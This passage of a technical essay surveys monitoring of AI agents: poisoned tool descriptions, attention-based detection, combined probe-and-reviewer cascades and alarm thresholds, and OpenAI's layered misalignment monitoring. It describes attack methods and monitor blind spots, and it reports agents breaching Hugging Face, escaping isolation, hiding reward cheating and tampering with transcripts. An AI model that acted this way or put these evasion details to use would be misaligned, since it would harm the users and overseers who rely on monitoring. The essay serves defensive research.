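With two real credentials, eight fakes and a miss rate β of 1%, the chance of detection is about 79%. An attacker who knows which credentials work can avoid the fakes, and disguising the stolen text would raise β.

### Poisoned tool descriptions

An attacker can also make an agent leak a secret through a tool call before the agent has read any email or web page. Under MCP, the standard for connecting agents to tools, each server supplies descriptions of its tools, which go into the model's context. A malicious server can offer a tool whose description says that the agent must read a private key before it creates any directory. When the user asks for a new directory, the agent reads the key with a legitimate tool and never has to run the malicious one.

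The tool-call record shows a permitted tool reading a file, but not who prompted the call. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *MindGuard* that even CaMeL can fail here, because its planning model reads the tool descriptions. If a description contains an instruction to use the attacker's email address, the planner writes that address into its program, and CaMeL then treats it as if the user had supplied it.

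MindGuard looks for the source of a tool call in the model's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier token. After the model has written a call, MindGuard measures how strongly the call's tokens attended to the user's request, to earlier tool results and to each tool's description. It measures the tool's name and the arguments separately, so it can distinguish what influenced the choice of tool from what influenced the argument values.

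Some tokens attract a lot of attention whatever they mean, so MindGuard removes them first. It then squares the remaining attention weights and adds them up, so that many tiny weights don't look like one strong influence. For example, a thousand weights of 0.001 add up to 1, which is more than a single weight of 0.5. Their squares add up to 0.001, compared with 0.25 for the single weight.

The resulting influence w gives a score for every tool that the agent did not call:

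score = w(uncalled tool) / ( w(user's request) + w(called tool) )

In a normal call, most of the influence comes from the request and the called tool's own description. If their influences are 0.5 and 0.3 and an uncalled tool's is 0.02, the uncalled tool's score is 0.02 / (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.025. If a poisoned description raises the uncalled tool's influence to 0.4 and the request's falls to 0.1, the score rises to 0.4 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 1. MindGuard raises an alarm when any score exceeds a threshold and flags that tool as the suspected source.

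Wang and colleagues tested MindGuard with five open models on a benchmark of poisoned descriptions. They compared calls in which the agent followed the poisoned instruction with calls in which it read the instruction but ignored it, so MindGuard had to detect whether the agent followed the instruction as well as whether it had read it. The AUROC was between 0.908 and 0.991, and between 0.971 and 0.999 when the harmless cases contained no poisoned description. MindGuard identified the right source for 95.5% to 100% of the attacks it detected. The table shows the trade-off for Qwen3-8B without written reasoning.

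| Threshold | Poisoned calls caught | False alarms when the agent ignored the poison | False alarms without any poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% | 38.9% | 7.5% |
| 0.5 | 97.1% | 13.1% | 1.5% |
| 0.7 | 94.1% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.9 | 91.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

This is the best evidence so far that internal monitoring can catch an attack whose calls look legitimate, though the Qwen3-8B figures come from only 68 poisoned calls. The analysis takes less than a second and needs no extra run of the model, so the harness can wait for the result before executing the call.

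The benchmark results do not include a separate score for attacks that change a call's arguments, but Wang and colleagues describe one such case, in which a description included an instruction to add 25 to the longitude of every driving destination. Qwen3-8B, this time with written reasoning, called the right navigation tool with the wrong coordinates, and MindGuard's score was 0.38. MindGuard would have missed the attack at a threshold of 0.5 and caught it at 0.3, but the lower threshold also flagged 8.2% of the harmless calls without any poison and 30% of those in which the agent ignored the poison.

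MindGuard's standard score also counts only the influence of tool descriptions. In the yoga case, the planted instruction is in a tool result, so even a strong influence from it would not raise the score. Wang and colleagues suggest adding policies about which sources may influence a call, but barring tool results from influencing calls would also block many ordinary tasks, since an agent often has to use one tool's output in the next call.

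Attackers might also find wording that changes the tool call without drawing much of the model's attention. Wang and colleagues argue that this would be difficult, because an instruction must strongly influence the model to replace the user's request. They did not test text optimized to evade MindGuard, and they acknowledge that attention weights don't always reveal what caused an output.

*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) describes an attack in which a malicious tool takes over the name of a legitimate one, so the agent passes its data to the attacker in what looks like an ordinary call. Replacing the tool during a session worked only before the agent's first call to it. MindGuard would probably miss this attack because it treats the influence of the called tool as legitimate. Checking where each tool comes from seems more promising than monitoring calls or activations.

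### Harmless steps with a harmful result

Suppose Emma's assistant opens a list of salaries, copies some of the figures into the meeting summary and emails the summary to the client. The assistant is allowed to read her files, write summaries and email that client, so a monitor that checks each call separately could approve every call. FIDES could block the email because it records who is allowed to read each source, and the client isn't allowed to see the salaries. A monitor that reads the whole session could also detect that the email contains figures from the salary list.

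Researchers have built attacks that use this principle. *STAC* (2025) uses a language model to design chains of two to six calls in which every call except the last must look harmless. In *AgentLAB* (2026), the attacker takes a task that the agent would refuse, breaks it into individually harmless calls, and writes a prompt for each. If the agent refuses a step, the attacker rewrites that prompt. The attacker writes the agent's prompts, unlike in indirect prompt injection.

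Planted text can also take effect over several steps. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) describes how an agent may run several normal queries and reads before it makes an unauthorized call. A monitor that compares every call with the user's request can still stop that last call if it is unacceptable on its own. The salary example doesn't meet this condition, because Emma did ask for an email to the client.

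To reduce false alarms, some monitors don't check read operations. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) exempts 44 of AgentDojo's 69 tools because they only read the user's own data, which it considers harmless until the agent writes or sends something. It does check the tool that opens web pages, since a web address can contain stolen data. The exemption is reasonable as long as the check on later writes and sends takes into account what the agent has read.

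Chauhan and Revankar measured how much a monitor misses when it checks one reply at a time. They wrote 50 conversations of 20 turns each, in which an agent gradually revealed a secret. Three detectors that checked each reply separately caught 0% to 12% of the leaks. A fourth, which kept a running total of the estimated information about the secret in each reply, caught 90% and blocked no harmless conversations.

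The running total could never block a leak that finished within two replies, because its estimate cannot exceed about 4.1 bits per reply and the limit was 10 bits. An attacker could also reset the total by starting new conversations. The test was small and synthetic, and it used text replies, but a monitor could keep the same kind of total for tool-call arguments.

Researchers have mostly not tested whether internal monitoring would do better on such sequences. Wang and colleagues leave attacks over several turns to future work. Raghav's probe was weak at predicting whether an agent would ever leak its secret. A probe that reads only the current activations may have the same problem as a check on a single call, because the agent may not be doing anything harmful at that moment.

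### Harm without a tool call

A tool-call monitor doesn't check the agent's answer, so it misses attacks that do their harm there. An attacker could use the planted calendar entry to make the assistant give Emma the time of her class and then ask her to confirm her password on a fake website. The tool calls would be the same as in a clean run. An answer can also leak data through a link with a secret in its address, which Chauhan and Revankar include in their threat model.

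Internal monitoring has an advantage here because the model computes activations whether it writes a tool call or an answer. Chauhan and Revankar's results support this for stolen credentials, and results from the Gemini probes support it for users who ask for help with cyberattacks. An operator without access to activations could catch some of these attacks by adding a separate classifier that reads the agent's answers.

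### Alarms after an irreversible action

Some monitors, such as Zavrak's classifiers and Google's review service, may detect an attack only after it has succeeded. If a review takes a minute and the agent makes a call every five seconds, the agent will make about twelve more calls before the review finishes.

The harm from this delay depends on whether someone can reverse the action. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a system that records the effects of tool calls and tries to undo them after a failure. Undoing a call requires an inverse operation, such as deleting a calendar event the agent created, and the right inputs, which a language model sometimes supplies. No inverse operation exists for sending a password to an attacker. The owner can change the password, but the attacker keeps any information already obtained with it.

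A tool-call monitor can stop an irreversible call without advance warning if the harness waits for the monitor's check before executing it. Waiting for every call would slow the agent, so an operator might let it search the calendar freely and hold only emails, payments and deletions. This works only if the monitor can recognize the bad call, which is difficult when the call contains a changed address or a disguised secret.

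Internal monitors can raise an alarm earlier than tool-call monitors. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* recommends reading activations when a tool result arrives, so that the system can stop the agent before it commits to a harmful call. However, an early alarm may mean only that the agent has read planted text, and it can't prevent a harmful call unless the harness acts on it instead of just logging the probe's score.

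## Combining internal and tool-call monitoring

An operator with access to both activations and tool calls can run two monitors on the same agent. In the yoga case, a probe could read the activations as the calendar listing enters the context. A reviewer (a language model that checks the agent's actions) could then compare the finished call to `send_email` with Emma's question. The value of the second monitor depends on how the operator combines the two monitors and on whether both miss the same attacks.

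### Three ways to combine two monitors

The operator can raise an alarm if either monitor fires. An attacker then has to evade both, but the operator gets the false alarms of both. Requiring both monitors to fire removes most false alarms, but an attacker then has to evade only one.

Requiring both monitors to flag a case also saves money, because the more expensive monitor has to check only the cases that the cheaper one flagged. Researchers call this arrangement a cascade. The second monitor never checks an attack that the first one missed, so the first needs a low threshold for flagging.

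The remaining option is to train a single score on the outputs of both monitors, for example by logistic regression:

p = σ(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + b)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two monitors' scores, used in place of a probe's activations. The joint score depends on how high each score is, not just on whether each monitor fired. Suppose that each monitor alone fires above a score of 3, and that the joint monitor fires when the two scores add up to more than 4. An email that scores 2.5 on both would trigger neither monitor alone but would trigger the joint one. An email with 3.2 from the probe and −3 from the reviewer would trigger the probe but not the joint monitor. However, the operator needs labelled attacks scored by both monitors, and has to refit the weights whenever either monitor changes.

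The way the two monitors are combined also affects how early the harness can respond. If either monitor can raise the alarm, the harness can respond as soon as the calendar listing arrives. If the alarm needs both outputs, the harness has to wait for the finished call and loses the probe's lead time. One compromise is to let the probe alone trigger a mild response, such as the warning that AGRI adds to the agent's reasoning, and to block the call only if the reviewer also flags it.

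### Shared blind spots

Suppose the probe catches 95% of attacks and flags 5% of harmless cases, while the reviewer catches 90% and flags 2%. If their errors are independent, 0.5% of attacks escape both (0.05 × 0.10) and 85.5% are caught by both (0.95 × 0.90). Among harmless cases, 0.1% are flagged by both (0.05 × 0.02) and 6.9% by at least one (1 − 0.95 × 0.98).

Now suppose that the reviewer misses 80% of the attacks that the probe misses, and still misses 10% overall. Out of 1,000 attacks, the probe misses 50, and the reviewer misses 40 of those. The reviewer also misses 60 attacks that the probe catches, which leaves 890 that both monitors catch.

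| Monitor or rule | Harmless cases flagged, independent errors | Attacks caught, independent errors | Attacks caught, shared misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 5% | 95% | 95% |
| Reviewer alone | 2% | 90% | 90% |
| Alarm if either fires | 6.9% | 99.5% | 96% |
| Alarm only if both fire | 0.1% | 85.5% | 89% |

When the probe and the reviewer tend to miss the same attacks, adding the reviewer under the "either" rule raises detection by one percentage point instead of 4.5. A reviewer that caught only half of all attacks would help more if its errors were independent of the probe's, bringing the pair to 97.5%. An operator choosing a second monitor should therefore care more about how many attacks both monitors would miss than about the second monitor's detection rate on its own.

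Shared misses slightly help the "both" rule, but shared false alarms make it much worse. If the reviewer also flagged a fifth of the harmless cases that the probe flags, the pair's false-positive rate would be 1% instead of 0.1%. At the earlier rate of one malicious step in 10,000, a million steps would then produce about 10,000 false alarms instead of 1,000, alongside fewer than 100 detected attacks. An unfamiliar but legitimate task could easily cause this overlap, since it may produce both unusual activations and an unusual sequence of calls.

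An operator can measure this overlap only by running both monitors on the same attacks and counting the attacks that both miss, which requires many attacks. Sinha's main test set has 141 unsafe runs. A probe that catches 95% of them would miss about seven, too few to tell whether the reviewer tends to miss the same runs.

Internal and tool-call monitors have some different blind spots. A filter that searches outgoing emails for a password misses an encoded one, while MIRAGE's probe can detect the act of encoding. Conversely, a probe that detects planted directives would not be expected to flag a false refund total, but a check against the order record would catch it. If the planted calendar entry only gives the wrong time for Emma's class, though, the activations and the calls both look normal, and no rule for combining the monitors will help. Defenses such as CaMeL and FIDES may complement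 the monitors, but they don't correct a false time either.

### The cost of checking everything

A cascade is worth building if the first monitor uses far less compute than the second and still catches most of the cases that matter. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) measured both compute and detection performance in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They trained probes to detect conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. The probes used activations from layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers.

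GPT-4o generated the training conversations. McKenzie and colleagues discarded those that a classifier could label from telltale words alone, then tested the probes on six outside datasets, including medical notes and conversations with tool use. GPT-4o labelled the outside datasets too, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

The probes ranked cases about as well as language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using roughly a millionth of the computation. An operator who has to run a second model just to obtain activations would lose most of this saving.

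At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither could work alone where a false alarm directly affects users. They suggest using probes as a first filter, with a false-positive rate of 20% to 40%. That share of harmless traffic would still go to the more compute-intensive monitor, so the filter would cut that monitor's workload by a factor of only about 2.5 to 5.

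Unlike the "both" rule, their own cascade ranks all conversations by probe score and sends those closest to the median to a language model, because the probe is least certain about them. Those conversations get the average of the two monitors' scores, and all others keep the probe's score. For a given computing budget, the cascade did better than either monitor alone. It helped even when the language model was the fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B, which on its own did worse than the probe. This is evidence that the two monitors made different mistakes.

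Sending the language model the conversations that score closest to the median suits McKenzie and colleagues' test data, where half the conversations are high-stakes and the median falls roughly where the two groups meet. If one step in 10,000 is an attack, the median step is harmless. The cascade would then use its budget on harmless steps near the middle and never send the language model the highest-scoring steps, where attacks are most likely. An agent's operator would have to send those steps instead. McKenzie and colleagues found that selecting from the top and bottom of the ranking was less consistent, but they tested this on balanced data.

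A small amount of labelled data from the setting where the probes would run improved them considerably. Adding 32 conversations helped, and with more the probes outperformed Llama-3.3-70B prompted as a classifier. A cascade could supply such data continuously by using the more compute-intensive monitor's classifications as labels, but the probes would also learn that monitor's mistakes.

Goodfire similarly claims that its reward-hacking probes for Kimi K3 and two other open models make real-time monitoring possible at scale, whereas having a second language model judge the outputs is "slow and prohibitively expensive". As an example of that scale, it cites an Anthropic investigation of 481 million transcripts. A probe with a 5% false-positive rate would pass about 24 million of those to a reviewer. If the probe and reviewer together had a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about 481,000 alarms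 would remain, still far too many for people to read closely. Goodfire proposes using the alarms to pause runs in which a model is cheating and to find broken training tasks that invite cheating. False alarms matter less for the second use, because many alarms on the same task would stand out even if some were wrong.

### Visible records and activations at usable thresholds

An operator who combines monitors needs to know how many attacks the combination catches at an acceptable false-alarm rate. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested this on four tasks. For each task, Gao built a monitor that uses only the visible record, a monitor that uses activations, and a joint monitor trained on the scores from the other two. To keep the joint monitor from relying too heavily on those scores, Gao computed them on cases the first two monitors had not been trained on.

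The four tasks differ in what the monitors predict:

- **High-stakes inputs:** whether an input from the data of McKenzie and colleagues is high-stakes. The visible-record monitor uses only the words.
- **Refusals:** whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request, judged before it writes anything. The visible-record monitor also uses three forecasts from a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters.
- **AgentDojo:** whether Qwen2.5-7B will carry out a planted instruction, judged just after it has received the tool result that contains it. The visible-record monitor uses words, facts about the tools and three Qwen forecasts.
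- **SuiteCRM:** whether a browser agent will fail a task in a program for managing customer relations, judged before each action. The visible-record monitor resembles the one for AgentDojo.

Gao set the thresholds on separate harmless cases, aiming for at most 5% or 10% false alarms with 95% confidence. With 100 harmless cases, a threshold at the fifth-highest score would give about 5% false alarms on average, but the rate could be noticeably higher by chance. Gao therefore used the second-highest score for the 5% target and the fifth-highest for the 10% target.

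The confidence requirement also sets a minimum number of harmless cases. If a monitor's true false-positive rate were above 5%, the chance of seeing no false alarm in 59 independent harmless cases would be below 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. In general, a target rate α needs at least

m ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

harmless cases. This comes to 29 for a rate of 10%, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%.

The table shows how the monitors performed on test cases at these thresholds. "Caught" is the share of positive cases that a monitor flagged. For the refusal task, this is the share of refusals that it predicted.

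| Task | Monitor | AUROC | Harmless flagged, 5% target | Caught, 5% target | Harmless flagged, 10% target | Caught, 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | Visible record | 0.940 | 0.3% | 37.8% | 5.0% | 66.6% |
| High-stakes inputs | Activations | 0.945 | 1.0% | 50.0% | 2.0% | 64.6% |
| High-stakes inputs | Joint | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64.2% | 2.3% | 74.2% |
| Refusals | Visible record | 0.899 | 4.7% | 61.3% | 11.8% | 74.1% |
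| Refusals | Activations | 0.934 | 1.8% | 71.9% | 8.7% | 77.8% |
| Refusals | Joint | 0.935 | 2.4% | 71.9% | 9.1% | 78.2% |
| AgentDojo | Visible record | 0.786 | 2.7% | 5.3% | 20.0% | 57.9% |
| AgentDojo | Activations | 0.803 | 0.0% | 5.3% | 18.7% | 52.6% |
| AgentDojo | Joint | 0.799 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 20.0% | 57.9% |
| SuiteCRM | Visible record | 0.850 | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold |
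| SuiteCRM | Activations | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold |
| SuiteCRM | Joint | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold |

Combining the monitors helped most on high-stakes inputs. At a target false-positive rate of 5%, the joint monitor caught 26 percentage points more cases than the visible-record monitor (95% confidence interval, 15 to 43 points). The monitors' actual false-positive rates differed, but the advantage doesn't depend on that difference. The visible-record monitor needed a false-positive rate of 5.0% to catch about as many cases as the joint monitor caught at 0.7%. At the 10% target, the gain was about 8 points, and the confidence interval included zero.

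On refusals, adding activations to the visible record improved results by about 11 points at the 5% target and 4 points at the 10% target, but the joint monitor did no better than activations alone at the 5% target. Of the 969 test requests, 207 also appeared in the official training data. On the other 762, the joint monitor still beat the visible-record monitor, by 71% to 62% at the 5% target.

Before analyzing alarm rates, Gao required every monitor to catch at least 80% at both targets, but none did. The 80% threshold was a choice, but an operator might have expected better from AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.96.

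### Gao's results on agents

Adding activations brought no such gain on AgentDojo. At the 10% target, the joint monitor and the visible-record monitor caught the same 22 of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. At the 5% target, the visible-record monitor caught two and the joint monitor caught one. Gao had some earlier evidence of this, because the joint monitor had also ranked cases slightly worse than the visible-record monitor on the data used for fitting.

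The thresholds also failed to carry over to new user tasks, where all three monitors flagged nearly twice as many harmless cases as the 10% target allowed. Gao calculates that a gap as large as the one for activations would occur in only 0.17% of experiments if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution. The pooled rates also hide differences between environments. At the 5% target, every attack that any monitor caught and both false alarms were in AgentDojo's Slack environment.

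Gao's way of counting cases makes these results look worse than they would for an agent that tries each task once. Each case covers ten attempts at the same attacked task, and one alarm on any safe attempt counts against the monitor. If a monitor had a 5% false-positive rate per attempt and the attempts were independent, 40% of cases with ten safe attempts would produce at least one false alarm. This method suits an operator whose system retries tasks and who has to deal with every alarm.

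Gao also recalculated the results using only the first attempt. At the 5% target, the visible-record monitor caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases and the joint monitor caught 2, both without false alarms. At the 10% target, each caught 9. There are too few cases to rank the monitors, but the results give no evidence that activations helped.

Another activation monitor, which averaged the activations over the whole prompt, reached an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 unsafe cases at the 5% target. Gao presents this as the clearest sign that a monitor with a high AUROC can still be useless as an alarm. The AUROC compares single attempts while the detection rate is for groups of ten, which weakens the contrast, but catching none of the 38 cases would be a failure at any AUROC.

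For SuiteCRM, Gao had only 23 independent harmless tasks for calibration, too few to set a usable threshold for the 10% target, which required 29. The monitors therefore raised no alarms. Hundreds of recorded browser actions could not make up for the missing tasks because actions from the same task are not independent.

Gao also notes that the same text always produces the same activations, so a perfect monitor of that text could predict anything the activations predict. Activations help only because real text monitors are imperfect or receive less of the text than the model does, as when a gateway's logs leave out Emma's question. This fits the earlier finding that trained text classifiers often match probes. It also means that the large gain on high-stakes inputs is partly due to comparison with a weak visible-record monitor, which used only words.

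An operator might do better by training a monitor for the low false-positive rates at which it will run. Gao tried this on refusals. The AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at a target false-positive rate of 10%, detection rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. A similar attempt for the 5% target lowered detection from 71.9% to 57.4%. Gao tried this after seeing the test results, so the improvement at 10% is only suggestive.

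The agent experiments used one model with 7 billion parameters, one layer and, for AgentDojo, one type of attack. AgentDojo supplied 38 unsafe cases, below Gao's minimum of 40. No attacker adapted to the monitors. The visible-record monitors read the record before the agent acted, so Gao measured what activations add to monitoring the text available at that moment. Gao didn't test adding a probe to a check of the finished call, the combination that would matter most in the yoga case.

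Monitoring activations may still be cheaper than monitoring the visible record. Recording activations added no measurable delay when Gao's Qwen agent handled one request at a time and a 0.067% delay when it handled eight at a time, whereas the visible-record monitor needed forecasts from a model twice the agent's size. Even a probe that adds no accuracy can save money as the first stage of a cascade.

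### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI uses such a cascade to monitor its own agents for misalignment, meaning behavior the company does not intend, such as deception or unauthorized access. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 29, 2026) lists four layers that lead up to a human response. The table is based on NDTV Profit's account.

| Layer | What it reads | Which cases reach it |
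|---|---|---|
| 0: activation probes | The model's activations | All monitored traffic except the workloads that skip this layer |
| 1: reviewer model | Recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | Traffic the probes flag, a random 5% of the rest, and everything that skips the probes |
| 2: investigating agent | The agent's available transcripts; it can also run code in isolation | Cases the reviewer flags |
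| 3: automated investigation | Transcripts compared with network logs, system telemetry and past incidents | Cases from sensitive workloads, such as training runs and evaluations |

The design reserves the most resource-intensive work for a small share of cases. OpenAI tunes the probes to catch as much as possible and accepts false alarms. Later layers can dismiss these, but they cannot recover a case that an earlier layer dropped. If each of the four layers forwarded 95% of the real incidents it received and their errors were independent, only about 81% would reach a person.

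Layer 3 adds evidence that neither activations nor tool calls provide. It could expose the compromised mail server that secretly copies Emma's summary, but only if an earlier layer had flagged the case and logging like OpenAI's covered the server.

The random sample addresses the main weakness of a cascade, that nobody reviews what the first stage passes. OpenAI is still evaluating whether its probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026). The sample hardly improves the odds of catching any one incident. If the probes catch 95% of incidents, it raises the share that reaches the reviewer to only 95.25%. But if the probes miss 59 incidents because of the same blind spot, there is a 95% chance that the sample includes at least one. The sample can also be used to estimate how many incidents the probes miss. Three confirmed incidents in the sample would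 suggest about 60 in all the unflagged traffic.

This safeguard adds to the reviewer's workload. If the probes flag 5% of traffic, a 5% sample of the rest nearly doubles it. The sample also can't reveal an incident that the reviewer fails to recognize, so a blind spot shared by the first two layers would go undetected.

OpenAI bypasses the probes and sends two workloads straight to the reviewer, namely reinforcement learning (training by reward) of its most capable models and its internal use of Codex. NDTV Profit gives the probes' sensitivity as the reason, which may mean that they would flag so much of this traffic that screening would save little. The reviewer checks the agent at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to free up context. OpenAI is also moving toward checks at least every 30 minutes. For these agents, which it watches most closely, OpenAI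 relies on reading what they write and do, so the layered system is not evidence that probes work on them.

### The Hugging Face replay

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. Diario TI reports that OpenAI acknowledges a gap in coverage, because the incident began in evaluations where its misalignment monitors were not running. Better monitors or a better rule for combining them would have made no difference at that point. If incidents are spread evenly across an operator's workloads, a pair of monitors that catches 99.5% of incidents where it runs, but covers only 90% of workloads, catches about 90% overall, which is less than a single probe that catches 95% and covers every workload.

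OpenAI later replayed the recorded behavior with its strengthened monitors. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment, more than 30 hours before the actual breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this would have left enough time to intervene.

The replay shows that the system can detect this incident. Detecting a new one would be stronger evidence, because OpenAI expanded the system in response to this incident and knew what kind of behavior the monitors had to catch. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation. An alert from the whole system also doesn't show how much the probes contributed to it.

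A real incident from September is better evidence. During a training run, a model reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. OpenAI says that its monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Frontier training runs don't use the probes, so the layers that read the record probably caught the incident. One success also doesn't show how many incidents the system missed.

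OpenAI's monitoring coverage has grown since July. Diario TI reports that OpenAI monitors every reinforcement-learning run, every evaluation and every environment with tool access for models at least as capable as its flagship, GPT-6 Astra. For somewhat less capable models, it monitors most workloads. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, describes the monitoring as covering "most internal and external deployment settings", including all internal deployments with tools.

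That post presents monitoring as one of several safeguards, so that if one fails, another can limit the harm. Like the "either" rule, this depends on the safeguards failing in different cases. Several of the monitoring layers rely on what the agent writes. OpenAI has seen agents keep cheating for reward while hiding it in their reasoning, and Goodfire says models involved in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with their own transcripts. A misleading record could weaken both the reviewer and the investigating agent at once. Activations and network logs help because a model can't alter them simply by writing something different, although training can change what the activations reveal.

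OpenAI tries not to teach its models to hide their behavior from monitors. When a monitor flags a case during training, the company leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the case in the training data, so the model gains nothing by hiding. The monitors run alongside training without delaying it, so a harmful action may finish before anyone reviews it, although some critical alerts pause the workload automatically.

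Customers get a reduced version of the system. For selected external uses of its most capable models, OpenAI can pause a conversation where the product supports it and show the user what the monitors found. It doesn't routinely pass these cases to its own human reviewers, partly for privacy reasons. Businesses can have the alerts sent to their own security teams, which must then decide whether the agent was attacked, misbehaved or merely did something unusual.
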